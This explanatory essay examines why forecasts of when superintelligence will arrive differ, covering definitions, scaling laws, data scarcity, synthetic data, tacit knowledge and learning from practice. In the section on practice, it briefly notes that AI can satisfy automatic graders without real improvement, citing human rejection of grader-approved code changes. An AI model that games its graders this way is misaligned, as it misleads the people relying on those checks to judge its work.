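# Why the date of superintelligence is uncertain: data, feedback, long tasks and reliability

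## What superintelligence means and why its date is disputed

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that clearly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, engineering, law, business strategy and writing. No such system exists as of December 2026, though AI already outperforms leading specialists at some tasks, most visibly in mathematics. Some researchers expect superintelligence within a year or two, while others expect it to take a decade or several decades. The longer estimates rest mostly on several suspected obstacles: a shortage of training data, tasks whose results are hard to check, work that takes weeks or months, small errors that accumulate, weak learning on the job, and limits on how much AI can speed up AI research.

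Arguments about the date of superintelligence often treat three separate questions as one: whether it is possible at all, whether current methods can produce it, and when it will arrive. Someone can believe that current methods will produce superintelligence but still expect it to take decades, because they think the money or the data will come slowly.

Few people in this debate deny that superintelligence is possible. Williams (2026), who is sceptical of early dates, rejects the idea that human abilities depend on something machines could never replicate in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. His doubts are about speed and scale. Even if AI stalled at the level of an ordinary person, a developer could run millions of copies of it, each working far faster than a human. In *From AGI to ASI*, a long study from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) find it hard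 to argue that such a workforce would fall short of superintelligence. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the very fast scenario *AI 2027*, says it is confident that superintelligence will eventually exist. But even this group acknowledges that nobody can confidently name the year.

### Two places to set the bar

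Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, by their definition, must outperform large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually everything. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because, with newer technology, they might spend the decade building a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. An AI that equals human experts in every field without surpassing them falls between these definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

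The Legg-Hutter score is a mathematical measure of intelligence. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. Each extra bit in a task's shortest description halves its weight. Nobody can compute the score exactly. The scale is continuous and has no natural threshold at the human level, so the point where "super" begins is a convention.

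The AI Futures Project divides the same path into milestones, two of which come up often. A superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, is an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. Under the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an AI meets the second milestone if it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

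The group places superintelligence beyond TED-AI. A superintelligence must exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional. For the narrower case of AI research, the group defines that margin in standard deviations. If the best researcher in a company is one in a thousand, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the AI would have to be about 9.3 above it. No human population contains anyone that far above the median.

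The same forecaster, using the same evidence, will give different dates for different milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an SAR in 2027, but they give a TED-AI only a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. DeepMind's bar would be met later still, because a TED-AI need only match individual experts.

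Surveys show a much larger effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the time an economy takes to adopt a technology, but 69 years seems too long for adoption alone to explain. They also report that wording alone can shift answers about a single milestone by ten to fifteen years. The survey predates most of the progress described below, so the gap between its dates now matters more than the dates themselves.

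Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Some forecasts that seem to conflict are also about different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people mean by "timelines", including the date when some capability exists, the date when it changes the physical world, and the date after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome.

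### How developers build today's systems

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run trillions of words of text through it, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. The model learns grammar and chemistry without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict text. For example, a system that can follow a proof can more easily predict the proof's next line.

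Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, something scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a programming task, the score can come from a program that runs the code and checks the output. Because the model is no longer imitating people, it can surpass the best human performance. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess without any human games and reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. However, the method only works on tasks whose results can be scored. Genewein and colleagues report that in the past year these later stages of training have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more.

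After training, a model's parameters usually stay frozen. The model can use what a user tells it during a task, but the task doesn't change the model itself. Two techniques improve results without changing the parameters. In test-time reasoning, the model uses extra computing power to reach a better answer, either by writing out long chains of intermediate steps or by making several attempts and comparing them. A model can also be run as an agent, which means that a surrounding program runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, receives the outcome, and chooses again until the task is done.

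Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, treats pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time reasoning and the software around agents as the four drivers of progress. He found in October 2026 that all four were still working, and that most forecasters, himself included, had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months. These findings are a good reason to distrust anyone who announces a plateau today, but they are weaker evidence about whether one will come in 2029.

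The results by December 2026 are impressive but uneven. According to Williams, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and AI found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. The length of software tasks that models can complete has recently doubled every three to four months. Genewein and colleagues report that AI helped translate a program of half a million lines into another programming language in under two weeks. They also list continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after training), very long tasks and robust planning as clear weaknesses of today's models.

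### The chain of reasoning behind early dates

The case for an early date is a chain, and it needs every link.

Genewein and colleagues start from existing trends. They estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which the study rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". How much a tenfold increase improves ability is much less certain. One obstacle is data, since larger models have needed more text and the supply of good human text is finite. If models also need far more examples than a person does to learn a skill, more computing power alone may not help much.

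The next step is for AI to take over AI research, which the AI Futures Project divides into two stages. AI first automates coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. It then acquires research taste, the judgement to choose a direction, pick the experiments worth running and draw the right conclusions from the results. An AI that matches the best human researcher at both is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Several obstacles could prevent this. A research project lasts months, so an agent that loses track of its work after a few days cannot run one. Even a small error rate at each step can ruin a long job. And research taste is hard to train by reinforcement learning, because no program can quickly score a choice of direction.

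Progress then accelerates as better AI researchers build even better ones, and each cycle is shorter than the last if nothing else interferes. Suppose the speed-up that AI gives to research doubles in the first year. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take a little over three years, but if each takes 20% longer, they take about 26 years. The fast pattern comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* forecast. The slow one was the median case in its December 2025 model when only research taste improved and computing power stayed fixed. In the same model, doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Progress can slow because good ideas become harder to find and the experiments needed to test them use scarce computing power. Depending on how these obstacles balanced against the gains from better researchers, the model's simulations ranged from superintelligence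 within months of an SAR to a burst of progress that faded.

The last step in the argument is from AI research to every other field. Mowshowitz expects this to happen quickly, since an SAR can start building the more general system. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. An AI that excels at improving AI still needs data about medicine, management or diplomacy, and many tasks in those fields have no clear measure of success. Workers in those jobs also learn a great deal by doing them, which a frozen model does not. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. That estimate is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but only weak evidence that the ability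 will extend to other fields.

### Seven bottlenecks, and the replies to them

Genewein and colleagues give a broader list of things that might slow progress from AGI to superintelligence, along with factors that could offset each one.

| Bottleneck | Why progress might slow | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Models outgrow the supply of good training data | Simulations, AI-generated data, self-play, methods that need less data |
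| Economic and natural resources | Money, chips and energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, large construction programmes |
| Insufficient paradigm | Large pretrained networks may never reach AGI, even with reinforcement learning and tools | Extensions of the method or a replacement, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries go first and later ones cost more | Large numbers of cheap, capable AI researchers |
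| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data | Large groups of AIs, learning by interaction with the world |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody knows how to score general ability above the human level quickly and reliably | AI-written tests, AI assistance for human judges |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public backlash lead to limits on development | Commercial and international competition |

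Most of these are the obstacles from the chain under other names. Resources and deliberate slowdown differ because they depend on what investors will pay for and what societies will permit. Forecasters often leave deliberate slowdown out. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume no substantial slowdown of this kind, so their dates describe how fast progress could be, and the real date could be later for purely political reasons.

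The study calls the relative importance of each bottleneck an open research question. It suggests that a shortage of data may slow progress rather than block it if computing power can generate what people have not written, and that the increasing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly once there are many AI researchers. It presents evaluation as a greater concern and calls it an unsolved problem.

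### Permanent limit, delay or one-time cost

How far an obstacle pushes back the date depends on whether it is a permanent limit, a delay or a one-time cost. A permanent limit is a level that a method cannot pass however much anyone spends on it. A delay slows progress, or stops it until somebody finds a way around the obstacle. A one-time cost is the price of a known remedy that somebody must pay for only once.

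Suppose that models are poor at managing warehouses because nobody has written down how good managers do it. If firms record a few hundred managers for a year and the next model learns the job from the recordings, closing the gap takes a small, one-time effort, because every copy of that model then has the skill, whereas human trainees must each learn it separately. If the recordings become outdated whenever the work changes and someone must make new ones, the gap causes continuing delay. If the model learns everything the managers know but can't improve further because it gets no feedback on which decisions would have been better than theirs, training on recordings has reached its limit, though another method might go further.

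These cases look alike in advance, but the history of the field favours delays. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that computers once could not tell a cat from a car, play Go well or hold a coherent conversation, and that researchers overcame each of these limits. This record is stronger evidence about whether obstacles can be overcome than about how long that takes. Telling cats from cars took decades, and the supplement concedes that nobody knows how long any remaining obstacles would take to overcome.

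An obstacle's effect on the date also depends on whether it must be overcome before AI can automate AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, but in December 2025 he made an exception for continual learning and data efficiency. He thought progress on them so far might cover only a small fraction of the distance to human level. Yet he doubted that AI needs either to automate most AI research, and he expected the missing breakthroughs to follow soon after that. On this view, a weakness that prevents the automation of research could delay superintelligence by many years, because humans must fix it at human speed, while one that matters only afterwards might add months. The argument is strongest for weaknesses that a better algorithm can fix. If a field lacks data, someone still has to collect it, and a clinical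 trial does not finish sooner just because a capable AI ordered it.

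## Running short of human text, and how much data models need

Developers' computing power has grown much faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, write that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples each year. If larger models need more text to be worth training, developers will at some point have enough computing power to train a better model but not enough new text.

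### When compute grows and text does not

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts how well a larger model will do. It predicts the model's loss, which is the average penalty per token (a word or word fragment) on text outside the training set. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that developers should increase model size and training text together, doubling one whenever they double the other. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected an error in one of the original fits and arrived at this formula:

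L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first number is the lowest error any model could reach, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The second term is the error added by using too small a model, and the third is the error added by training on too little text.

Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The second term is therefore 0.082 and the third is 0.075, which puts the model 0.157 above the floor. Training compute is roughly six times N times D, so a developer with a hundred times the computing power could use ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which would reduce the gap to 0.069. Without more text, the developer could only make the model a hundred times larger, and the gap would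 be 0.092. Even an infinitely large model would leave a gap of 0.075, which is larger than the gap from increasing both parameters and text tenfold.

The formula somewhat understates the problem, because it treats a shortage of text as equally harmful to every model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on between 100 million and 400 million tokens and found that having less text hurt the larger models more. With the usual training settings, a larger model can even do worse than a smaller one. When Kim and colleagues allowed only 200 million tokens, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger model had overfitted, meaning it had memorised quirks of its training text at the expense of learning patterns that hold elsewhere.

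### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the research group Epoch AI estimated when human text for training would run out. The group started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes or 1,750 tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, it got a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It judged that 10% to 40% of this text was good enough to train on but that developers could reuse the good part several times, which made the stock equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens. It expected the stock to grow by 0% to 10% a year.

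Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the largest that a developer had disclosed held about 15 trillion tokens. At that pace a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years. The full projection, which also allowed for limits on computing power, gave a median date of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032. The date would come about a year earlier if developers "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than is optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The size of the stock has little effect on the date because demand was growing so fast. Twice as much text would have postponed it by less than ten months.

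Since then, disclosed training sets have grown much more slowly. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table of openly released models last updated in February 2026, lists 15.6 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, about 40 trillion for its Llama 4 Scout in April 2025 and 28.5 trillion for the Chinese model GLM-5 in February 2026. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger version of DeepSeek's V4, another Chinese model from 2026. If the old trend had continued, the largest sets would have reached about 90 trillion tokens by mid-2026.

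So text had not run out by 2026 in the projection's sense, at least for these models, since V4's training set was about a ninth of the effective stock. (Leading American companies rarely publish such counts, so theirs may be larger.) Growth may have slowed because developers ran short of text worth adding, or because they found that reinforcement learning was a better use of the money. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. It says that a lack of good internet text held progress back in 2025, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

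A growing share of new web text is also AI-generated. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation, so the 3% growth overstates how much text people are adding. The stock is also uneven across languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If 1.3% of pages means about 1.3% of tokens, the indexed web holds under 7 trillion tokens of Chinese, a fifth of what DeepSeek used for V4. Chinese developers evidently train on other languages too.

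### Why people do not run short

A child learns to talk, read and reason from a tiny fraction of this text. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million words, or 270 million tokens at Epoch's rate of 0.8 words per token. DeepSeek trained V4 on about 120,000 times as many tokens. If the person actually takes in ten times as many words a day, the ratio is still 12,000.

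This difference in sample efficiency is what turns a large stock into a small one. Epoch's 300 trillion tokens would supply more than a million human upbringings. For a language model, the scaling law implies that halving the cost of too little text takes 6.7 times as much text. Starting from 33 trillion tokens, the first halving needs about 220 trillion, which the effective stock can just about provide. The second needs almost 1,500 trillion. (Both figures stretch the formula far beyond the training runs behind it, so they are only a rough guide.)

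Text runs short first on subjects that people have written little about. Forethought gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Models learned it well because their training data includes millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that explain or use it. The original paper alone would not have been enough for them, though a good graduate student could learn the idea from it.

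Comparing only word counts makes people seem to need less data than they do, however. A child also learns by seeing, hearing and touching things, and by finding out what happens when a cup falls off a table. The figure of 270 million tokens includes none of this. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than the self-driving car company Waymo needed. But that teenager has already spent about sixteen years judging distances and watching things move.

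Evolution also prepares humans to learn before they are born. The genome could encode a good method of learning and some useful assumptions about objects and other people, which would explain how humans learn from so little data. It can't hold anything like the amount of text a model trains on, because its roughly three billion letters would fit in less than a gigabyte, whereas V4's training text probably takes up more than a hundred thousand gigabytes. If the genome does encode such a method, then a learning method better than the one models use now can be quite compact.

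The comparison is also unfair to models because some of their training text is used to learn a breadth of subjects that no human knows. A frontier model can answer questions about tax law in one language and organic chemistry in another. Even so, these corrections seem unlikely to close a gap of four or five orders of magnitude.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. In a formula that Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, take from earlier work by Niklas Muennighoff and others, U unique tokens and R extra passes are worth

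U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

fresh tokens, where R\* is a constant that researchers estimate from experiments. If R\* is 4, the first extra pass is worth 88% as much as new text and the tenth only 9%, and no number of passes can make the text worth more than five times its real size. Epoch used that fivefold figure as its upper limit for repetition.

Newer experiments show that this formula overestimates the benefit of repetition, which eventually makes a model worse. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over the same text. Adding a penalty for overfitting made the formula fit their results much better. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R × N / U, so it doubles when the model is twice as large or the amount of unique text is halved. In the more detailed version, each extra pass adds more to the penalty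 than the one before.

Their results change what a developer should do with spare computing power. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed budget, the standard scaling law recommended ten passes with a model of 700 million parameters, and theirs recommended three passes with a model of 2.2 billion. They trained both. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a reader as unsure about the next token as the model is.)

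Stronger regularisation also helps a lot. Regularisation means methods that discourage memorising, such as weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training. Lovelace and colleagues cut the overfitting penalty by about 70% by using ten times the usual weight decay. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about thirty times the usual amount, and that with this change larger models were consistently better again. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which worked better than putting the same total number of parameters into one model. They estimate that their best recipe, given unlimited computing power, would match the standard recipe while using 5.17 times less text. A developer would not have to run the whole group of models afterwards, because a single small model can be trained to imitate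 the group. The one Kim and colleagues trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage.

Xu and colleagues got a smaller gain, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, by hiding random tokens in the input so that the model could not rely on memorised wording. They also found that diffusion language models lost most of their large apparent advantage over ordinary models on scarce data once both kinds had strong weight decay. Diffusion models fill in hidden tokens throughout a passage, while ordinary models predict the next token.

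All these tests were tiny. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used 200 million tokens, which is close to the amount of language a person takes in but about 165,000 times less than DeepSeek used for V4. Their scaling laws predict that the gains will persist with more text, but nobody has published a test of this at full scale. A fivefold saving is also a one-time gain. If demand grew 2.4-fold a year again, that growth would use up the saving in less than two years.

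### Other media, and text that models write

Villalobos and colleagues concluded that neither the web's images nor its video would add enough data to prevent a shortage. They estimated the images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and the video at 1,350 trillion. Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps another two quadrillion, but they thought that using these would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would gravely breach privacy. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

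Models write text far more cheaply than people do, and developers already use that text for training. According to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a training mix that was 40% synthetic text and 15% rewritten web pages. Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens of training data include over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. The French company Pleias trained two very small models only on synthetic text, which it generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

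The worry about this practice is model collapse, in which models that train on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in several types of model in 2024, according to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026). Rare material disappears first, and the output becomes increasingly bland and average.

To see why, suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence out of a thousand. A model learns that frequency perfectly and writes a thousand sentences, which become the only training data for the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case no later model can learn it. After ten rounds, the chance that the phrase has been lost is about 84%. But if each new model also trains on the original human text, the phrase is always there to learn. Villalobos and colleagues likewise found in the research literature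 that mixing human text with synthetic text reduced the damage. Developers keep their human text, so extreme collapse is unlikely. A milder collapse could still happen if AI-written web pages get into the part of the training data that is supposed to be human. DeepSeek filtered automatically generated pages out of V4's web data.

Synthetic text that doesn't cause collapse still has to contain something new to the model to be useful. Rewriting a page in five styles makes its facts easier to learn but adds no new ones. Checking the model's work does add something, because if a model attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and a program keeps only the correct proofs, the remaining text is better than what the model usually writes. This is why synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a further step, in which DeepSeek used reinforcement learning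 to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to match all of them.

The most radical way around the shortage is to drop text and let the system generate its own experience, as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours. The rules of chess let a computer simulate and score games perfectly, but for most other work somebody has to build the practice environment. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that human expertise is the main constraint. A shortage of good practice environments then replaces the shortage of text. Money can relieve it to some extent, and AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing power for each thing the model learns, especially when tasks are long.

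### Does software progress make the shortage irrelevant?

Forethought mainly replies that the quantity argument misdescribes progress. Better software means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, so a forecast that relies on better software does not depend on having more data. The research does not use up data either, because researchers can run a thousand experiments on the same text. The human brain shows that far more efficient learning is possible, and AI researchers working at great speed might discover how to do it.

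The first half of this is right, and it shows that a fixed stock of text is not a permanent limit. But it is uncertain how fast models' need for data is falling. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements cut the computing power needed for a given result about 2.5-fold a year, but they could not say how much of that came from using less data. Forethought's essay also concedes that it is unclear how far language models' sample efficiency has improved at all, and that much of the measured progress, which is supposed to make data unnecessary, may have come from better data.

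A method can also save data while using more computing power. Hiding input tokens, as Xu and colleagues did, needs more computation at every training step, and so does training eight models instead of one. Both methods would therefore look worse on a measure of computing efficiency. For most of the field's history, text was plentiful and computing power was scarce, so researchers had little reason to look for methods like these. Past progress is therefore a poor guide to future savings in data, which could be larger or smaller. The recent experiments are encouraging partly because large savings came from quite ordinary methods, including raising a setting that other researchers had left thirty times too low.

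But five times less data is still far from 12,000 times less, let alone 120,000. Nobody knows whether many more improvements of this kind could close the gap or whether that will take a different way of learning. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects automated researchers to find the answer quickly. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that inventing new paradigms is probably what such researchers would be worst at. He also objected that even a very efficient learner cannot learn from data that does not exist.

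## Skills that no one has recorded or that no human has

More text does not help a model learn a skill that the text leaves out. Forethought divides data problems into quantity, coverage and quality. Quantity is the amount of data of a kind that developers already have, such as encyclopedia articles or programming exercises. Coverage is whether the data contains a skill. For example, a developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one. Quality is how well the data demonstrates the skill. Problems with coverage and quality would remain even if the supply of ordinary text were unlimited.

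### Knowledge that stays in the workplace

Much skilled work depends on tacit knowledge, which people haven't written down and often can't fully explain. Tom Reed gave Transformer the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. If TSMC wanted to teach an AI to run its factories, every employee could wear a camera, narrate their work and advise the AI when it had problems. The cameras would show what people do, the narration would give some of their reasons, and the advice would fill gaps that nobody noticed until the AI tried the work.

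Reed suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that the first round of training would fail, and that learning to use such unfamiliar data would take even longer. The first round might fail because the recordings lack information the model needs. For example, a video of an engineer glancing at a screen and changing a setting doesn't show which number on the screen mattered. The developer discovers the gap only when the trained model makes mistakes, and then has to record the work again. Peter McIntyre, who builds practice environments, told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Reed thinks problems like these could add several years.

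Forethought expects data collection to go much faster if people cooperate. If a thousand workers in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce 300 years of experience in four months. The recordings would include parts of projects longer than four months but no such project in full, so they would never show both a decision and its result three years later. That is a serious gap for learning to run a company, though it hardly matters for customer support. When a skill is specific to one person's role, Forethought expects the AI to shadow that person, which is slower.

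Companies may also refuse to share their data because it often sets them apart from competitors. Forethought replies that an AI developer could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or could train a private model that works only for that company. Private models would learn more slowly, since each would have only one firm's records. Distrust, employees' resistance and legal barriers could also hinder data sharing. Forethought still guesses that in competitive industries AI could automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion, a period of accelerating progress driven by AI improving its own software.

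### Practice with real consequences

Reed argues more generally in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that only the real world supplies the problems to practise on. What people write about a job is mostly description, commentary or advice, so a model trained on it resembles a chess program that has read chess commentary but never seen a game. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, AI would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make the same progress in programming. Ten billion hours is about five million years of full-time work. He thinks most occupations today are in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

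Developers currently fill such gaps one at a time. At Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, one engineer spends a week fixing one observed weakness in a model, according to Reed. Suppose the economy has a thousand kinds of job and models have a thousand such weaknesses in each. Fixing them all would take a million weeks, or about 20,000 engineer-years. At $300,000 a year per engineer, that is $6 billion, which the largest developers could afford. Finding people who know the work well enough would be harder than paying them. McIntyre's company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to build one type of environment, and he says few good specialists are available to hire.

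Simulated practice would be cheaper, but Reed doubts that a developer could tell whether it was improving the real skill. Even in programming, where checks are unusually good, he notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accept. An AI that improves itself against such graders may only get better at satisfying them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Transformer also describes a catch-22 in which models need data from messy real settings before they understand those settings well enough to simulate them.

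Reed adds that some information does not exist until people act. Whether customers will buy a new product depends on preferences that they reveal only by choosing, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not contain the answer. This argument is weaker than the one about graders, because human managers can't know their customers' choices in advance either and learn by launching products. An AI could surpass them by guessing better or by learning more from each launch, which would require contact with customers but not necessarily years of it.

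How long an AI needs to learn such a skill by trial and error depends on how soon results appear and how much harm mistakes do. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. In a case study cited by Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that the cars took decades to develop, although their developers followed a path similar to AlphaZero's. A car has to learn slowly because its mistakes can kill people, while a chess program can lose a million games in an afternoon without harming anyone.

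### Better data than people can supply

If a developer does record the best people in a field, the recordings set what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things humans have built. An expert's step-by-step demonstration of how to design an experiment is close to this ceiling, as is a practice task in which a model must reproduce a complex program that people wrote.

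While an AI is less skilled than the best humans, developers can improve its training data by drawing on skills that people already have. They filter out bad pages, or they replace casual workers with specialists. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its training data. But once an AI works as well as the best bankers, developers can't improve the data by hiring better ones. They have to create better data some other way, which Forethought expects to be harder.

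One way to make training data for these skills is to let a model think for longer and then train the next model on the results. A model might spend hours on a problem it would normally answer in a minute. Its successor learns to give the better answer immediately, and can then spend hours improving on that. AlphaZero worked this way. A neural network suggested promising moves, a search looked ahead and chose better ones, and training taught the network to predict the search's choices, so the next search started from better suggestions. AlphaZero also played against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models could do something similar with the answers they produce for millions of users.

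The method works only while longer thinking gives better answers, and Genewein and colleagues note that today's models stop benefiting fairly soon. It also needs a way to tell better answers from merely longer ones, because otherwise the next model learns the mistakes along with the insights.

Developers can also set problems that are easier to pose and check than to solve. For example, a developer can ask for a program that gives the same outputs as an existing one but runs twice as fast, then check the result with tests and a timer, even if nobody knows how to write such a program. Forethought points out that human experts already build practice tasks that lead to data above the human level. AI's proofs of famous open problems show that a model can exceed the human level where a program can check its work.

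Forethought therefore expects a single slowdown when AI passes the ceiling. It also suggests the slowdown may be small, because data in many areas has already been approaching the ceiling and progress there may not have slowed. This is stronger evidence about mathematics and programming, where developers can make and check new problems unusually easily, than about management or diplomacy.

### New techniques arrive without textbooks

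AI research has its own coverage problem, which would appear only after AI became good at research. Forethought expects AI to match human researchers while still learning much less than they do from each example. It would make up for this by working faster, running in many copies and having read millions of pages about current techniques. If it then invented something as important as the Transformer, the invention would lack the many tutorials and programs from which models learned about the Transformer. The AI could therefore be worse at working with its own invention than with the method it replaced, and its research ability could fall back below the human level. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax".

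Inventors can understand their own inventions poorly. Forethought notes, for example, that physicists understand general relativity far better today than Einstein did in 1917. The AI's own paper on a new technique would not be enough to teach the next model, so the AI would have to write a large and varied collection of programs, exercises and explanations. Developers could also improve models' sample efficiency or their ability to learn from material supplied during a task. Or they could avoid the technique when mastering it takes more effort than it is worth, but then they would lose the progress it offered.

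In AI research, the lack of recorded examples seems likely to cause a moderate delay. The AI can run programs that use a new technique, see which ones work and turn the results into training data, all inside a data centre. A new surgical technique would be harder to master because the examples would have to come from operations on patients.

### Can a model form concepts that its training text lacks?

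The paradigm tax applies to ideas that an AI has already had. Genewein and colleagues also consider an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human writing cannot go beyond the concepts that people have already formed. Humans took millennia to extract concepts such as force and causality from what they saw and did, while a model gets them ready-made from text. It might combine them faster than any person and remember more of them, but it might never add one of the same importance.

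Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right about the model, but a brilliant person with the same library would fail too. Getting from Newton's main work to general relativity took 228 years, many new instruments and generations of physicists. A fairer test would give the AI instruments and time, or ask it for a single step. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a single-step test. Developers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911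 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

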